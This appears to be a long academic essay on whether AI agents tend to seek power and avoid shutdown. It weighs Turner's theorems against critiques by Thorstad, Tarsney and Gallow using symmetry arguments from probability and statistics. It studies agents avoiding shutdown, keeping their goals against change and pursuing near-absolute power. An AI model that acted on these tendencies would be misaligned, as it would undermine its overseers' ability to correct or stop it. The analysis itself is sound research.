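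Comparisons of what is *optimal* for a single reward function never run in a circle, because an option is either optimal or not and there are no margins to ignore. Let N(X, Y) be the number of goals in an orbit for which X is optimal and Y isn't, and let q be the number for which Y differs from both X and Z. Sorting the goals by which options are optimal gives

N(X, Y) + N(Y, Z) = N(X, Z) + q and N(Y, X) + N(Z, Y) = N(Z, X) + q.

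If X has an n-fold majority over Y, and Y has an n-fold majority over Z, the left-hand total in the first equation is at least n times the left-hand total in the second. So N(X, Z) + q ≥ n·N(Z, X) + nq, and X has an n-fold majority over Z. The proof doesn't cover comparisons of POWER, or of the probability that an action is optimal under a distribution of reward functions, because those are matters of degree.

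A forecaster can also weaken the symmetry assumption by using a smaller group. To show that the agent at the two doors is at least as likely to go right as left, we only need a prior that stays the same when boxes A and B exchange their contents, however it treats box C. For the two-to-one ratio, the prior only needs to stay the same when the contents of the three boxes move around in a cycle, not when any two boxes are swapped. But if A stands for shutdown, even the smallest useful group has to exchange shutdown with something else, and designers who want a system to accept shutdown are trying to break that symmetry.

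### Could the agent easily have had a permuted goal?

Thorstad makes the related objection that permuted values are "motivationally inert". He considers an agent that, in the eight-state environment, values Off at 3, L₁ and L₂ at 2, R₁ and R₂ at 1, and the remaining states at 0. This agent switches itself off. Swapping the value of Off with that of one of the right-hand states makes going right optimal, and swapping it with that of L₁ makes going left optimal. For an agent that maximizes average reward, switching off is strictly best under only about 19% of all permutations of these eight numbers. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the permutations don't affect what it does.

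The objection is clearly right for an agent whose values we know. Turner and colleagues point out that their theorems hold even when we know which reward function the agent will optimize. But in that case we can work out the best policy directly, and the rest of the orbit adds nothing to the prediction.

Thorstad therefore looks for a reading on which the permutations would matter. The most natural is that an agent accepting shutdown is lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it permuted values. On this reading, if developers train many such agents, many of them will avoid shutdown.

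He answers with an example from his own life. Faced with an old lady who wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. He finds it implausible that, with different parents, genes and upbringing, he could easily have had these values the other way round. If he also values blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, helping is best under only 6 of the 24 permutations, but his chance of having turned out a criminal is hardly any greater.

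The n/K bound shows where this objection applies. Suppose that his chance of valuing help most is 0.999, however many crimes are possible, and that within each group the permutations are equally likely. With three crimes, n is 3 and K is 2,997. With 99 crimes, n is 99 and K is 98,901. K rises in proportion to n, so n/K is 1/999 in both cases. Thorstad expects the same for a superintelligent agent. He argues that it would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity.

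A defender of the argument can reply that we know far more about how people turn out than about how future AI systems will. Billions of people have grown up, and few of them rob old ladies for the sake of it. Without comparable evidence about AI systems, it's hard to justify a K in the thousands. This reply removes a reason to think that K is large, but it gives no reason to think that K is close to 1, which the original ratio requires.

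Another reply is that an agent can learn what people consider right without caring about it. This fits Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, intelligence alone doesn't make K large, and training would have to make it large. Thorstad's example doesn't settle the matter, because the person in it both knows that robbery is wrong and is motivated by that knowledge. Christian Tarsney discusses Bostrom's claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

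The defender can also settle for showing a lower probability. Tarsney observes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. If K is 10 and n is 2, the guaranteed minimum probability is one sixth, which is worrying too. If K is in the thousands and n is small, the guaranteed minimum is close to zero, though the actual probability could still be higher. Turner and colleagues do not model how agents acquire their values, so estimates of K have to come from studies of training.

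### Preferences that every goal shares

Some comparisons need no prior because they hold for every goal. The statistician David Blackwell found a classic example in the early 1950s. Suppose an agent receives a signal about the state of the world and then acts, and its utility depends on both the state and the action. One source of signals is a *garbling* of a second if we can produce the first source's signals by adding noise to the second's, without looking at the world again. A rounded thermometer reading is a garbling of the exact reading.

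By Blackwell's theorem, every possible agent does at least as well with source S as with source T exactly when T is a garbling of S. If T is a garbling of S, an agent with S can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with T. If T is not a garbling of S, then T allows some pattern of behaviour, a set of probabilities for each action in each state, that S doesn't allow. The patterns that S allows form a convex set, so some utility function ranks the missing pattern above all of them, and an agent with that utility function prefers T.

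Universal preferences of this kind are rare. Suppose one report reveals whether a die shows more than 3, and another reveals whether it shows a 6. The first carries 1 bit of information and the second only 0.65 bits. But someone rewarded for guessing correctly whether the die shows a 6 will always be right with the second report, and right only five times in six with the first. Someone rewarded for guessing correctly whether the number is above 3 will prefer the first report. Since neither report is a garbling of the other, neither is preferable for every goal.

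Tarsney finds the same pattern in choices that affect an agent's power. He models an agent that maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree, and describes each position by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can still bring about from there. If every lottery available from position B is also available from position A, no such agent strictly prefers B to A.

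The result is stronger when the smaller set lies in the *interior* of the larger one, meaning the larger set also contains all lotteries close to those in the smaller set. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can improve on its best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it strictly prefers the larger set. The agent will even accept some risk of failure to get the larger set. If the larger set is worth 0.9 to the agent, the smaller one 0.8 and failure 0, it will accept up to a 1/9 chance of failure.

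Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can no longer choose, so only one lottery is left. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving offers everything that being destroyed does. Free information has a similar advantage, because the agent can always ignore it. But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so he expects comparisons this clear to be rare.

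Using permuted copies allows more comparisons, but it requires the symmetric prior again, and even then extra options may not make a path more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so it offers a permuted copy of the upper lottery and an extra one. The agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, and a symmetric prior makes these equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it only benefits agents that would have gone down without it.

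Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents choose, even if we consider only symmetric priors. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent has two options. It can *exclude* one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine, or it can *boost* one outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leave each of the others at 1/12.

| Agent | Expected utility of excluding | Expected utility of boosting |
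|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A prior that produces only agents that are easy to please is symmetric if each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one, and under this prior all agents exclude. Another symmetric prior produces only agents that are hard to please, and they all boost. Tarsney also requires a prior to give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, but priors that meet this requirement can come as close to these two as we like. Any measure will therefore make a wrong prediction for some symmetric prior, whether it ranks excluding above boosting, below it, or equal to it.

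The ten utility functions of the first kind all favour excluding, and the ten of the second kind all favour boosting, so there is no orbit-level tendency either way. POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power defined without regard to how agents get their goals must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents do.

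He makes an exception for extreme cases. *Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can produce any lottery by randomizing, so its set of lotteries includes those available from any other position. Every expected-utility maximizer therefore finds absolute power at least as good as any other position, whatever its goal. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

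Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence will predict much more about future AI agents if they have a good chance of near-absolute power than if they live in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to it and trying to get it is usually risky. The argument also assumes that agents care only about final outcomes. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might turn down even absolute power.

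How much an agent will risk for absolute power depends on its goal. Suppose that success leads to the agent's best outcome, with utility 1, and failure leads to its worst, with utility 0. The agent will try only if its chance of success is greater than the utility it expects from not trying. An agent that expects 0.05 from not trying will take a gamble with a 10% chance of success, while one that expects 0.95 will turn down a gamble with a 90% chance.

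## How the choice of description changes the prediction

A forecaster who gives every permuted goal the same probability still has to decide what to permute. The Pac-Man example permutes the utilities of three outcomes: death, the cherry and the apple. Dividing the same game into five outcomes would give different odds under the same rule.

### Bertrand's three answers

The usual reason for equal weights is the principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities the same probability when nothing known favours one of them. The idea goes back to Laplace, and Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, credits John Maynard Keynes with the name. The principle works well for coins and cards, but Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, notes that ordinary probability theory has no rigorous version of it and that its use has often led to apparent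 paradoxes.

The best-known paradox comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In 1889 he imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. If we choose a chord of the circle at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

Let the circle have radius R. A chord whose midpoint is at distance r from the centre has length 2√(R² − r²), and the triangle's side has length √3·R. The chord is therefore longer exactly when r is less than R/2. There are at least three ways to continue:

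- *Choose the endpoints.* Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the chord's first endpoint. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side when its second endpoint falls on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
- *Choose the distance.* Pick a direction from the centre, then a distance r between 0 and R, with all distances equally likely. Half of them are below R/2, so the probability is 1/2.
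- *Choose the midpoint.* Pick a point inside the circle, with equal areas equally likely, and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. A circle of radius R/2 has a quarter of the full area, so the probability is 1/4.

The answers conflict because a distribution that is uniform in one quantity is usually uneven in another. For example, the outer half of the radius accounts for three-quarters of the circle's area.

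### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem had one right answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that we should be indifferent between problems instead of between events. Bertrand's problem doesn't specify which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies. If it has a definite answer, he reasoned, that answer can't depend on any of these, so the distribution of chords must be invariant under rotation, scaling and translation.

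Rotational invariance implies only that all directions are equally likely. It doesn't constrain the distance r, so on its own it allows any answer from 0 to 1.

Scaling does constrain the distance. Let G(x) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a fraction x of the radius from the centre. Now draw a smaller circle with the same centre, whose radius is a fraction *a* of the original. A straw that crosses the small circle has the same midpoint in both circles, and the small circle should have the same distribution as the large one. Therefore

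G(ax) = G(a) · G(x).

The solutions are the powers G(x) = x^q for positive q, so the answer to Bertrand's question is (1/2)^q. Choosing the distance corresponds to q = 1, and choosing the midpoint to q = 2. Choosing the endpoints doesn't fit, because it gives G(1/2) = 1/3 and G(1/4) ≈ 0.16, but the equation would then require G(1/4) = 1/9.

Translation invariance then determines q. Suppose the straws stay where they are and the circle slides a little. For straws lying in a given direction, this shifts every midpoint's position along the perpendicular, measured from the center, by the same amount. Only a uniform distribution over distance is unaffected, so q = 1 and the answer is 1/2.

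Jaynes tested this with a colleague, Charles Tyler, by tossing broom straws from standing height at a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the prediction closely. Jaynes argued that any distribution other than the predicted one would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and that someone who can't be sure of hitting the circle lacks the skill to produce such differences consistently. He accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution on a given circle, and he did not think that ignorance makes events equally frequent.

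Drory objects that the symmetries don't determine an answer until we specify how the chords arise. Suppose we throw darts, and each dart that lands in the circle marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle slides, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes. Invariance under translation now means that all points are equally likely, and the answer is 1/4.

Drory also gets 1/3 from the same three symmetries. An experimenter at the centre spins a needle to choose a point on the circumference, then spins it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. Nothing fixes the zero mark for either angle, so both angles must be uniformly distributed. He also tried a version with a pointed stick, balancing it upright on the circumference and letting go. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of these chords, or 34%, were longer than the triangle's side.

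On this view, Jaynes's choice to toss straws had already determined what "invariance under translation" meant, so his experiment did not confirm an independent calculation. The objection seems logically right to me, though Jaynes's calculation still holds for straws.

 

Drory himself recommends symmetry arguments for finding the right distribution once the procedure is known.

In other problems, even Jaynes could not find a symmetric answer. Suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If the share of wine is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the probability is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1, it is 1/3. Jaynes suspected that this problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can respect all the resulting symmetries.

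For an agent, the counterpart of tossing straws or throwing darts is whatever process gives the agent its goal.

### Three ways to die

Suppose Pac-Man's final screen shows where the ghost caught him, and the player can choose among three places to be caught. There are now five outcomes: three deaths, the cherry and the apple. We can assign five different utilities to them in 120 ways, and 72 of these (3/5) give a death the highest utility. When death was a single outcome, the share was 1/3. With k death screens, it is k/(k + 2).

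The theorems still hold, but they now favour death, because the set of deaths contains a copy of the set of survivals.

No useful prior is symmetric under both descriptions. If a prior is symmetric over the five outcomes, each death screen's utility has the same distribution as the cherry's. In the three-outcome description, death is worth as much as the best of its three screens, so symmetry requires the maximum of the screens' utilities to have that same distribution. This is possible only if the three utilities are always equal. By symmetry, the cherry's and the apple's utilities must then equal them too, so the agent never prefers any outcome to another.

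In a blog post, *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies to critics who suggest that a state might equally well be "a million different states". An agent's designers decide what information it receives and which actions it can take. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, the designers' choices and the rules of the environment determine the states. The claim that the ghost's victory is really 5 googolplex states is therefore a claim about how the agent encodes the game, and we can check that it is false.

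This reply fixes the number of states for a particular agent, but a forecaster may be asking about a system that nobody has designed yet. A designer could also add a serial number to every death screen and let the player choose it, which would multiply the states without adding anything that most people would expect an agent to care about. A forecaster needs to know which differences an agent is likely to care about, but the encoding determines only which ones it is able to care about.

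### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on this gap. He takes the eight-state environment and replaces Off with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but can never leave Dreamland. Each of these states stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by going left or right, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, all rewards differ, and the agent maximizes average reward. The agent could end up in any of 104 states, counting the two final states on each side, and the best of them is in Dreamland under 96% of permutations.

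Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers can easily remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland to enter. Defenders can instead reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states are and value them similarly. But if a hundred similar states attract an agent no more than one does, the fact that shutdown is a single state is no longer much reason to expect agents to avoid it.

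Accepting the prediction has a practical drawback that Thorstad doesn't discuss. An agent that prefers Dreamland to everything else would go there at once and do no work, so its designers would have to change its goal anyway.

The more promising reply is to agree that similar states have similar values, but to count features of the world instead of states, since goals may depend on features such as how much money the agent has or how many paperclips exist. A hundred ways to count sheep would then add little, while staying in the outside world might still let the agent affect many more features than shutdown does. This could rescue the prediction, but its defender would now need to know something about which features goals depend on, as well as the structure of the environment.

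### Goals over features

Turner worked out how the argument changes when goals depend on features. In one small gridworld, an agent can go left to reach one of two final states or right to reach one of three. Its reward depends only on the shape it is standing on. It can reach a triangle by going left, and a circle or a star by going right.

The count is the same as in the three-outcome Pac-Man example, with the triangle in place of death, so going right is optimal for at least 2/3 of the permutations of any three shape values. If every state can have its own reward, the original theorem guarantees only half, and even a stronger result that Turner conjectures would guarantee only 3/5.

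Other features can weaken or remove the tendency. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead. Swapping the rewards for those two outcomes turns every goal that favours life into one that favours death, so the odds of a goal favouring life are one to one, even if the agent could reach a thousand times as many states by staying alive.

In another of Turner's gridworlds, the features are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to negative coordinates and going right to positive ones. If both coordinates have positive weights in the reward, the agent goes right however we permute the weights. If both weights are negative, it always goes left. Neither direction is favored in every orbit, so there is no orbit-level tendency.

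### Goals over histories

A goal can also depend on everything that happens along the way. Suppose a player presses button L or R at each of three steps. If the first press is L, Pac-Man dies, and the screen then stays the same whatever the player presses. If the first press is R, he survives, and each later press takes him to the cherry (L) or the apple (R). The table gives the share of orderings in which death is best, assuming all utilities differ.

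| What the goal depends on | Items with their own utility | Items that involve death | Death is best in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final situation | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Everything the player sees | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Everything the player sees and presses | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |

The player can see only one sequence of screens after dying but four after surviving, because survival leaves two later moves with two destinations each. Goals about what the player sees therefore favour survival more strongly than goals about the final situation.

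If the description of a history includes button presses, dying also leaves four possible histories. The player can still press LL, LR, RL or RR, and a goal may rank one of these histories highest even though the presses do nothing. Each history that begins with L can be paired with the one that begins with R and continues with the same presses. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns goals that favour death into goals that favour survival and vice versa, so neither kind of goal is in the majority.

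Turner finds that, for optimal agents, instrumental convergence is strong for goals over histories of observations, moderate for goals over states, and absent for unrestricted goals over histories of actions and observations. Goals of the last kind can make any behaviour optimal, because we can assign utility 1 to every history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others.

A record of past actions can easily become part of the state, so these goals are less artificial than they may seem. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic's example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. The critic argues that if the state includes the blog, the environment becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and all states have equal POWER unless we choose the reward distribution carefully.

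Nobody would conclude that the blog removes the student's reasons to stay alive. The obvious explanation is that hardly any of the student's goals depend on what the blog contains. This is a plausible claim about the student's goals, but we can't infer it from the environment.

### Gallow's random desires

Dmitri Gallow uses a different symmetric prior and gets much weaker predictions. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose desires assign a number to each of finitely many possible worlds. He calls the desires "sampled randomly" if the forecaster's probabilities meet these conditions:

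- The value of each world has a continuous distribution with a density, so no exact value has positive probability.
- All worlds have the same expected value, μ.
- The distribution of each world's value is symmetric around μ.
- The values of different worlds are independent.

The spread may differ between worlds, so this prior need not be permutation-invariant. For some results, Gallow also assumes that all values come from the same normal distribution, which makes the prior permutation-invariant.

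He also assumes that a description of a world includes what the agent chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He calls such choices *grand-world* decisions. He makes this assumption because real agents may care about their own acts. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of pi may not want to stop calculating to turn people into raw materials.

In a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, because reflecting every world's value around μ reverses all the agent's preferences and leaves the prior unchanged. With more than two acts, or with several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases.

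*Leaving less to chance.* Suppose that act A leads to world W with probability P_A(W), and that all values are normal with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of A then has mean μ and standard deviation σ‖P_A‖, where

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

This number is 1 if A leads to a single world for certain, and 1/2 if it leads to four worlds with equal probability. An act with a larger number is more likely to be the best of three or more acts, and also more likely to be the worst. In an example with three acts, Gallow gets probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias is larger if one act is certain to lead to a single world and the other two spread their probability over a vast number of worlds. The certain act is then best about half the time, and the others about a quarter of the time each. In any grand-world decision with n acts, each act is best with probability at least 1/2^(n−1).

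An agent can either keep its present desires and choose between prizes *a* and *b* later, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds, while adopting new ones leads to a third, so it keeps its desires with probability above 1/2. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3.

An agent sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait, which keeps the later prizes available. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the later ones. If there are ten prizes and their values are identically distributed, it waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

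Gallow stresses that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Roulette offers more possible choices later, so an agent that picks the best overall plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

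Gallow's and Turner's results agree when the two describe a choice in the same way. Suppose Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and then choose between the cherry and the apple. Under Gallow's normal prior, too, going right is best with probability 2/3. If going right instead leads to a random fruit, the choice is between two fixed acts, and going right is best with probability 1/2.

Gallow's prior also depends on how finely we divide worlds. Suppose that a player can choose death, the cherry or the apple directly, and that death leads to one of three screens at random. If we treat the screens as three independent worlds, death is best with probability 29%. If we treat them as one world, the probability is 33%. If the player could choose the screen, the probability that one of the death screens is best would be 60%.

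### Should similar worlds have similar values?

An obvious objection to Gallow's prior is that the values of different worlds are not independent. Someone who likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one. The table shows how the probabilities change if some worlds have almost the same value. Everything else stays as before, and the values are still normal and identically distributed.

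| Choice | Worlds with nearly equal values | Independent values | With the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing death, with one of three screens at random | The three screens | 29% | 33% |
| Keeping one's desires | Getting *a* with old or new desires | 67% | 75% |
| Waiting on the first of ten days | The nine later prizes | 90% | 50% |

Similarity removes the penalty for chance when the agent cares little which world comes about. It also strengthens the bias towards keeping one's desires. If the agent prefers *b*, it keeps its desires, and if it prefers *a*, the two options are nearly equal, so it keeps them half the time. But similarity removes the bias towards waiting when the later prizes are nearly alike, because many similar options may be no more attractive than one.

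The objection doesn't change the even odds between two acts, because reflecting all values around μ also works when the values are correlated. But this result requires an agent with the opposite desires to be equally likely. That is hard to believe about a system that people have trained to be useful, since they would be less likely to produce one that wants to be useless.

### Reasons to prefer one description

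The best reason to prefer one description over another is knowledge of how goals arise. If an engineer assigns values to the triangle, circle and star by shuffling three cards, the shapes are the right things to permute, however many states have each shape. If the engineer instead draws a separate reward for every state, it is right to permute the states. Someone who doesn't know how the goals arose can still look for evidence, for example by training similar systems under different conditions and checking which differences between outcomes affect their behaviour.

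Physical symmetry can serve the same purpose with less detailed knowledge. In Jaynes's poker example, nobody specifies the order of the deck before the shuffle, so the probabilities of the hands shouldn't depend on it. If they did, we would conclude the dealer hadn't shuffled properly. Equal probability is therefore a testable claim about the shuffling.

A maze with mirrored halves may give grounds for treating left and right alike, provided that the training is also symmetric. Grounds for treating shutdown like other outcomes are much harder to find. A system usually earns reward in training by acting while it is running, and its designers may also train it to accept being switched off. These influences may have opposite effects, but both make shutdown different from other outcomes.

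A forecaster who can't choose between descriptions can look for predictions that hold under all of them, but this is a demanding test. Even preferences common to every goal, such as the preference for a larger set of lotteries, can disappear if goals also depend on what the agent did to reach an outcome. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision every available act is uniquely best for infinitely many possible desires.

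In the game with the buttons L and R, the probability that death is best is 1/3 if outcomes are described by the final situation, 1/5 if they are described by what the player sees, and 1/2 if they are described by what the player sees and presses. Under all three descriptions, death is no more likely to be best than survival. But if the player can choose between three death screens and cares which one appears, the probability rises to 3/5, so a forecaster needs a reason to rule out that description before relying on the result from the other three.

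## Where invariance fails in statistics and whether agents inherit the failure

A symmetry argument can lead to a poor answer even when everyone agrees on how to describe the problem. Statisticians have known of such failures since the 1950s, and three are serious enough to raise doubts about predictions for agents. The statistical papers don't discuss agents, so each conclusion here about whether a failure carries over to agents is an inference from the mathematics, not a published result.

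### Estimating several means at once

Suppose we measure p unrelated quantities once each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The true values form a list θ and the measurements a list X. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in the estimates. The obvious estimate is X itself, which has risk p at every θ. As with a single measurement, it is also the best estimate that respects translations.

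As Stein showed in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (1956), this estimate is *inadmissible* from three dimensions on: another estimate does at least as well at every θ and better at some. In fact, he found one that does better at every θ. With one or two dimensions, nothing beats X in this way. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, later gave an explicit formula for a better estimate:

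δ(X) = (1 − (p − 2)/|X|²) · X

Here |X|² is the sum of the squared measurements. The formula shrinks all the measurements towards zero by the same factor. For example, with ten measurements and |X|² = 16, it halves each of them.

Shrinking helps because the errors tend to make the list too long. On average |X|² exceeds |θ|² by p. To find the right amount of shrinkage, James and Stein replaced p − 2 in the formula with a constant b and calculated the risk:

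p − [2(p − 2)b − b²] · E(1/|X|²)

The bracket is positive when b lies between 0 and 2(p − 2), and there is no such b until p reaches 3. The best choice is b = p − 2. At θ = 0, the average of 1/|X|² is 1/(p − 2), so the risk is p − (p − 2) = 2, however many dimensions there are. In ten dimensions the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance of θ from zero | Risk of X | Risk of the James–Stein estimate |
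|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.4 |

The risk in the last column approaches 10 but never reaches it. Both estimates therefore have the same worst-case risk, and X is still minimax. The Hunt–Stein theorem and its extensions guarantee only this minimax property.

James and Stein report that several people suspected X was beaten because squared-error loss grows without limit. They showed that a similar estimate also beats X under a class of losses that grow more slowly, and that the errors needn't be normal. But the improvement is in the total risk, and Stein pointed out that the risk for a single component can rise sharply. If 99 of 100 true values are zero and the other is 10, good shrinkage cuts the total risk from 100 to about 50 but raises the risk for the exceptional value from 1 to about 25.

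### Too large a group

The James–Stein estimate shrinks towards a chosen point. Any point c works as well as zero, and the risk at θ = c is then 2. Stein remarks that every admissible estimate in three or more dimensions involves "an arbitrary choice". Translation symmetry is lost because moving the data no longer moves the estimate by the same amount.

The estimate still has rotation symmetry, because rotating X doesn't change its length and so the estimate rotates with it. Stein also proved that if no other rotation-symmetric estimate beats a given rotation-symmetric one, then no estimate of any kind does. Requiring rotation symmetry therefore does no harm, and the mistake was to require translation symmetry as well.

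Averaging explains the difference. Suppose some estimate beats a symmetric one. If the group is compact, like the rotations, we can average the better estimate over the group to get a symmetric estimate that also beats the original symmetric one, because a gain at some values of θ leaves a positive average gain. This can fail for translations. Far from zero, the James–Stein estimate improves on X by only about (p − 2)²/|θ|², so its average gain over larger and larger windows of shifts tends to zero, and the averaged estimate is X.

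### Is a symmetric forecast of an agent inadmissible?

The gain can't be lost when the group is finite. Suppose a forecaster assigns each of the three outcomes in the Pac-Man example a probability of being the agent's favourite. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the favourite and 0 for the others.

A forecast of equal probabilities has a loss of 2/3 whichever outcome the agent likes best. A forecast of 0.6 for death and 0.2 for each fruit has a loss of 0.24 if the agent likes death best and 1.04 if it likes either fruit best, for an average of 0.77 over the three cases. In general, the average loss is 1/3 plus the sum of the squared probabilities, and that sum is smallest when the probabilities are equal. Any other forecast therefore has a loss above 2/3 in at least one case.

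The same calculation works for a million outcomes, so there is no number of outcomes at which a forecaster can break the symmetry without doing worse in some cases, as an estimator can with three means. The forecaster has to know something about the agent to gain from breaking it. By this reasoning, Stein's failure does not carry over to forecasts of which outcome an agent likes best. The James–Stein estimate even keeps the relabelling symmetry, because reordering the measurements doesn't change the length of the vector they form.

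The failure would return in a different task, estimating how much an agent values each of ten states from one noisy measurement per state. If the goal were to minimize total squared error, the raw measurements would be an inadmissible estimate.

The danger of requiring too much symmetry does carry over to agents. Stein got a better estimate by giving up some symmetry while keeping rotations, which leave zero fixed. A cautious forecaster could likewise use only permutations that leave shutdown fixed, but would then lose the prediction about shutdown.

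### Estimating a covariance matrix

In the second failure, the symmetric rule isn't even minimax. A *covariance matrix* Σ records how much each of p quantities varies and how they vary together. An analyst has n observations, each a list of p numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, where n is at least p. Let S be the sum of the products X_iX_i′ (each observation times its own transpose). James and Stein use the loss

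L(Σ̂, Σ) = tr(Σ̂Σ⁻¹) − log det(Σ̂Σ⁻¹) − p,

which is zero when the estimate Σ̂ is exactly right.

Multiplying every observation by an invertible matrix A changes the units and mixes the quantities. It turns Σ into AΣA′, and the loss stays the same if the estimate changes in the same way. An estimate that changes this way for every A must be a multiple of S, and the best multiple is S/n, the usual sample covariance.

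Now suppose we require the estimate to respect only *lower triangular* matrices, which have zeros above the diagonal. For p = 2, such a matrix can rescale both quantities and add a multiple of the first to the second, but it can't add any of the second to the first. We can write S = KK′ with K lower triangular, and the permitted estimates are then KDK′, where D is diagonal with entries d₁ and d₂.

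Each of these estimates has the same risk at every Σ, so it is enough to calculate it when Σ is the identity matrix. In that case the squares of the three non-zero entries of K average n, 1 and n − 1, and the risk comes to

(n + 1)d₁ + (n − 1)d₂ − log d₁ − log d₂ + C,

where C doesn't depend on d₁ or d₂.

Full symmetry forces d₁ = d₂. The best common value is 1/n, and the risk is then 2 + 2 log n + C. If the two entries can differ, the best values are d₁ = 1/(n + 1) and d₂ = 1/(n − 1), and the risk is 2 + log(n + 1) + log(n − 1) + C. The difference is

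2 log n − log(n + 1) − log(n − 1) = −log(1 − 1/n²).

With two observations the risk falls from 2.54 to 2.25, a gap of about 0.29. With ten observations the gap is only 0.01. But the gap is the same at every Σ, so the usual estimate, unlike X in the problem of several means, has a higher worst-case risk than necessary.

### Why the average doesn't exist

The triangular matrices form an amenable group, so the best triangular estimate is minimax. The best fully symmetric estimate has a higher risk, so the group of all invertible matrices can't be amenable, because the two risks would then be equal. This was unclear for years. According to Eaton and George, Peisakoff asserted in 1950 that the group of all invertible matrices met Hunt and Stein's condition, but his proof had a gap. Kudo left the question open in 1955, and in 1957 Kiefer reported that Stein had a counterexample.

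The invertible 2 × 2 matrices contain a *free group* on two generators, which shows what goes wrong. Its members are strings of two moves and their inverses, and the only simplification is that a move next to its own inverse cancels. There are 4 strings of length 1, 12 of length 2 and 36 of length 3, and the number keeps tripling with each added move. So about two-thirds of the strings up to a given length have exactly that length.

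Hunt and Stein's growing windows work only if their edges become negligible. In the free group, the edge makes up most of the window, and no other choice of windows makes it negligible.

The triangular estimate, oddly, depends on the order of the quantities. James and Stein note that we can improve it by averaging it with the estimate from another order. So symmetry under relabelling helps here too, and the trouble comes from requiring symmetry under the much larger group of linear mixtures.

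### Finite and infinite sets of outcomes

Finitely many states have only finitely many permutations, so the Hunt–Stein inequality holds exactly and the covariance failure cannot occur.

An infinite set of policies doesn't change this, because the theorem depends on the group, not on how many things the group acts on. An agent that can randomize has infinitely many policies in an environment with three states, but there are only six ways to relabel the states.

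The failure can return when there are infinitely many outcomes, depending on which permutations the forecaster demands invariance under. Permutations that each move only finitely many outcomes form a union of larger and larger finite groups. *A non amenable group of piecewise projective homeomorphisms* (Lodha, 2015) states that such unions of amenable groups are amenable, that subgroups of amenable groups are amenable, and that the free group on two generators is not. The first fact makes the group of these finite permutations amenable. The group of *all* permutations of an infinite list contains that free group, so it isn't amenable. A forecaster who only swaps shutdown with one other outcome at a time stays within the amenable group.

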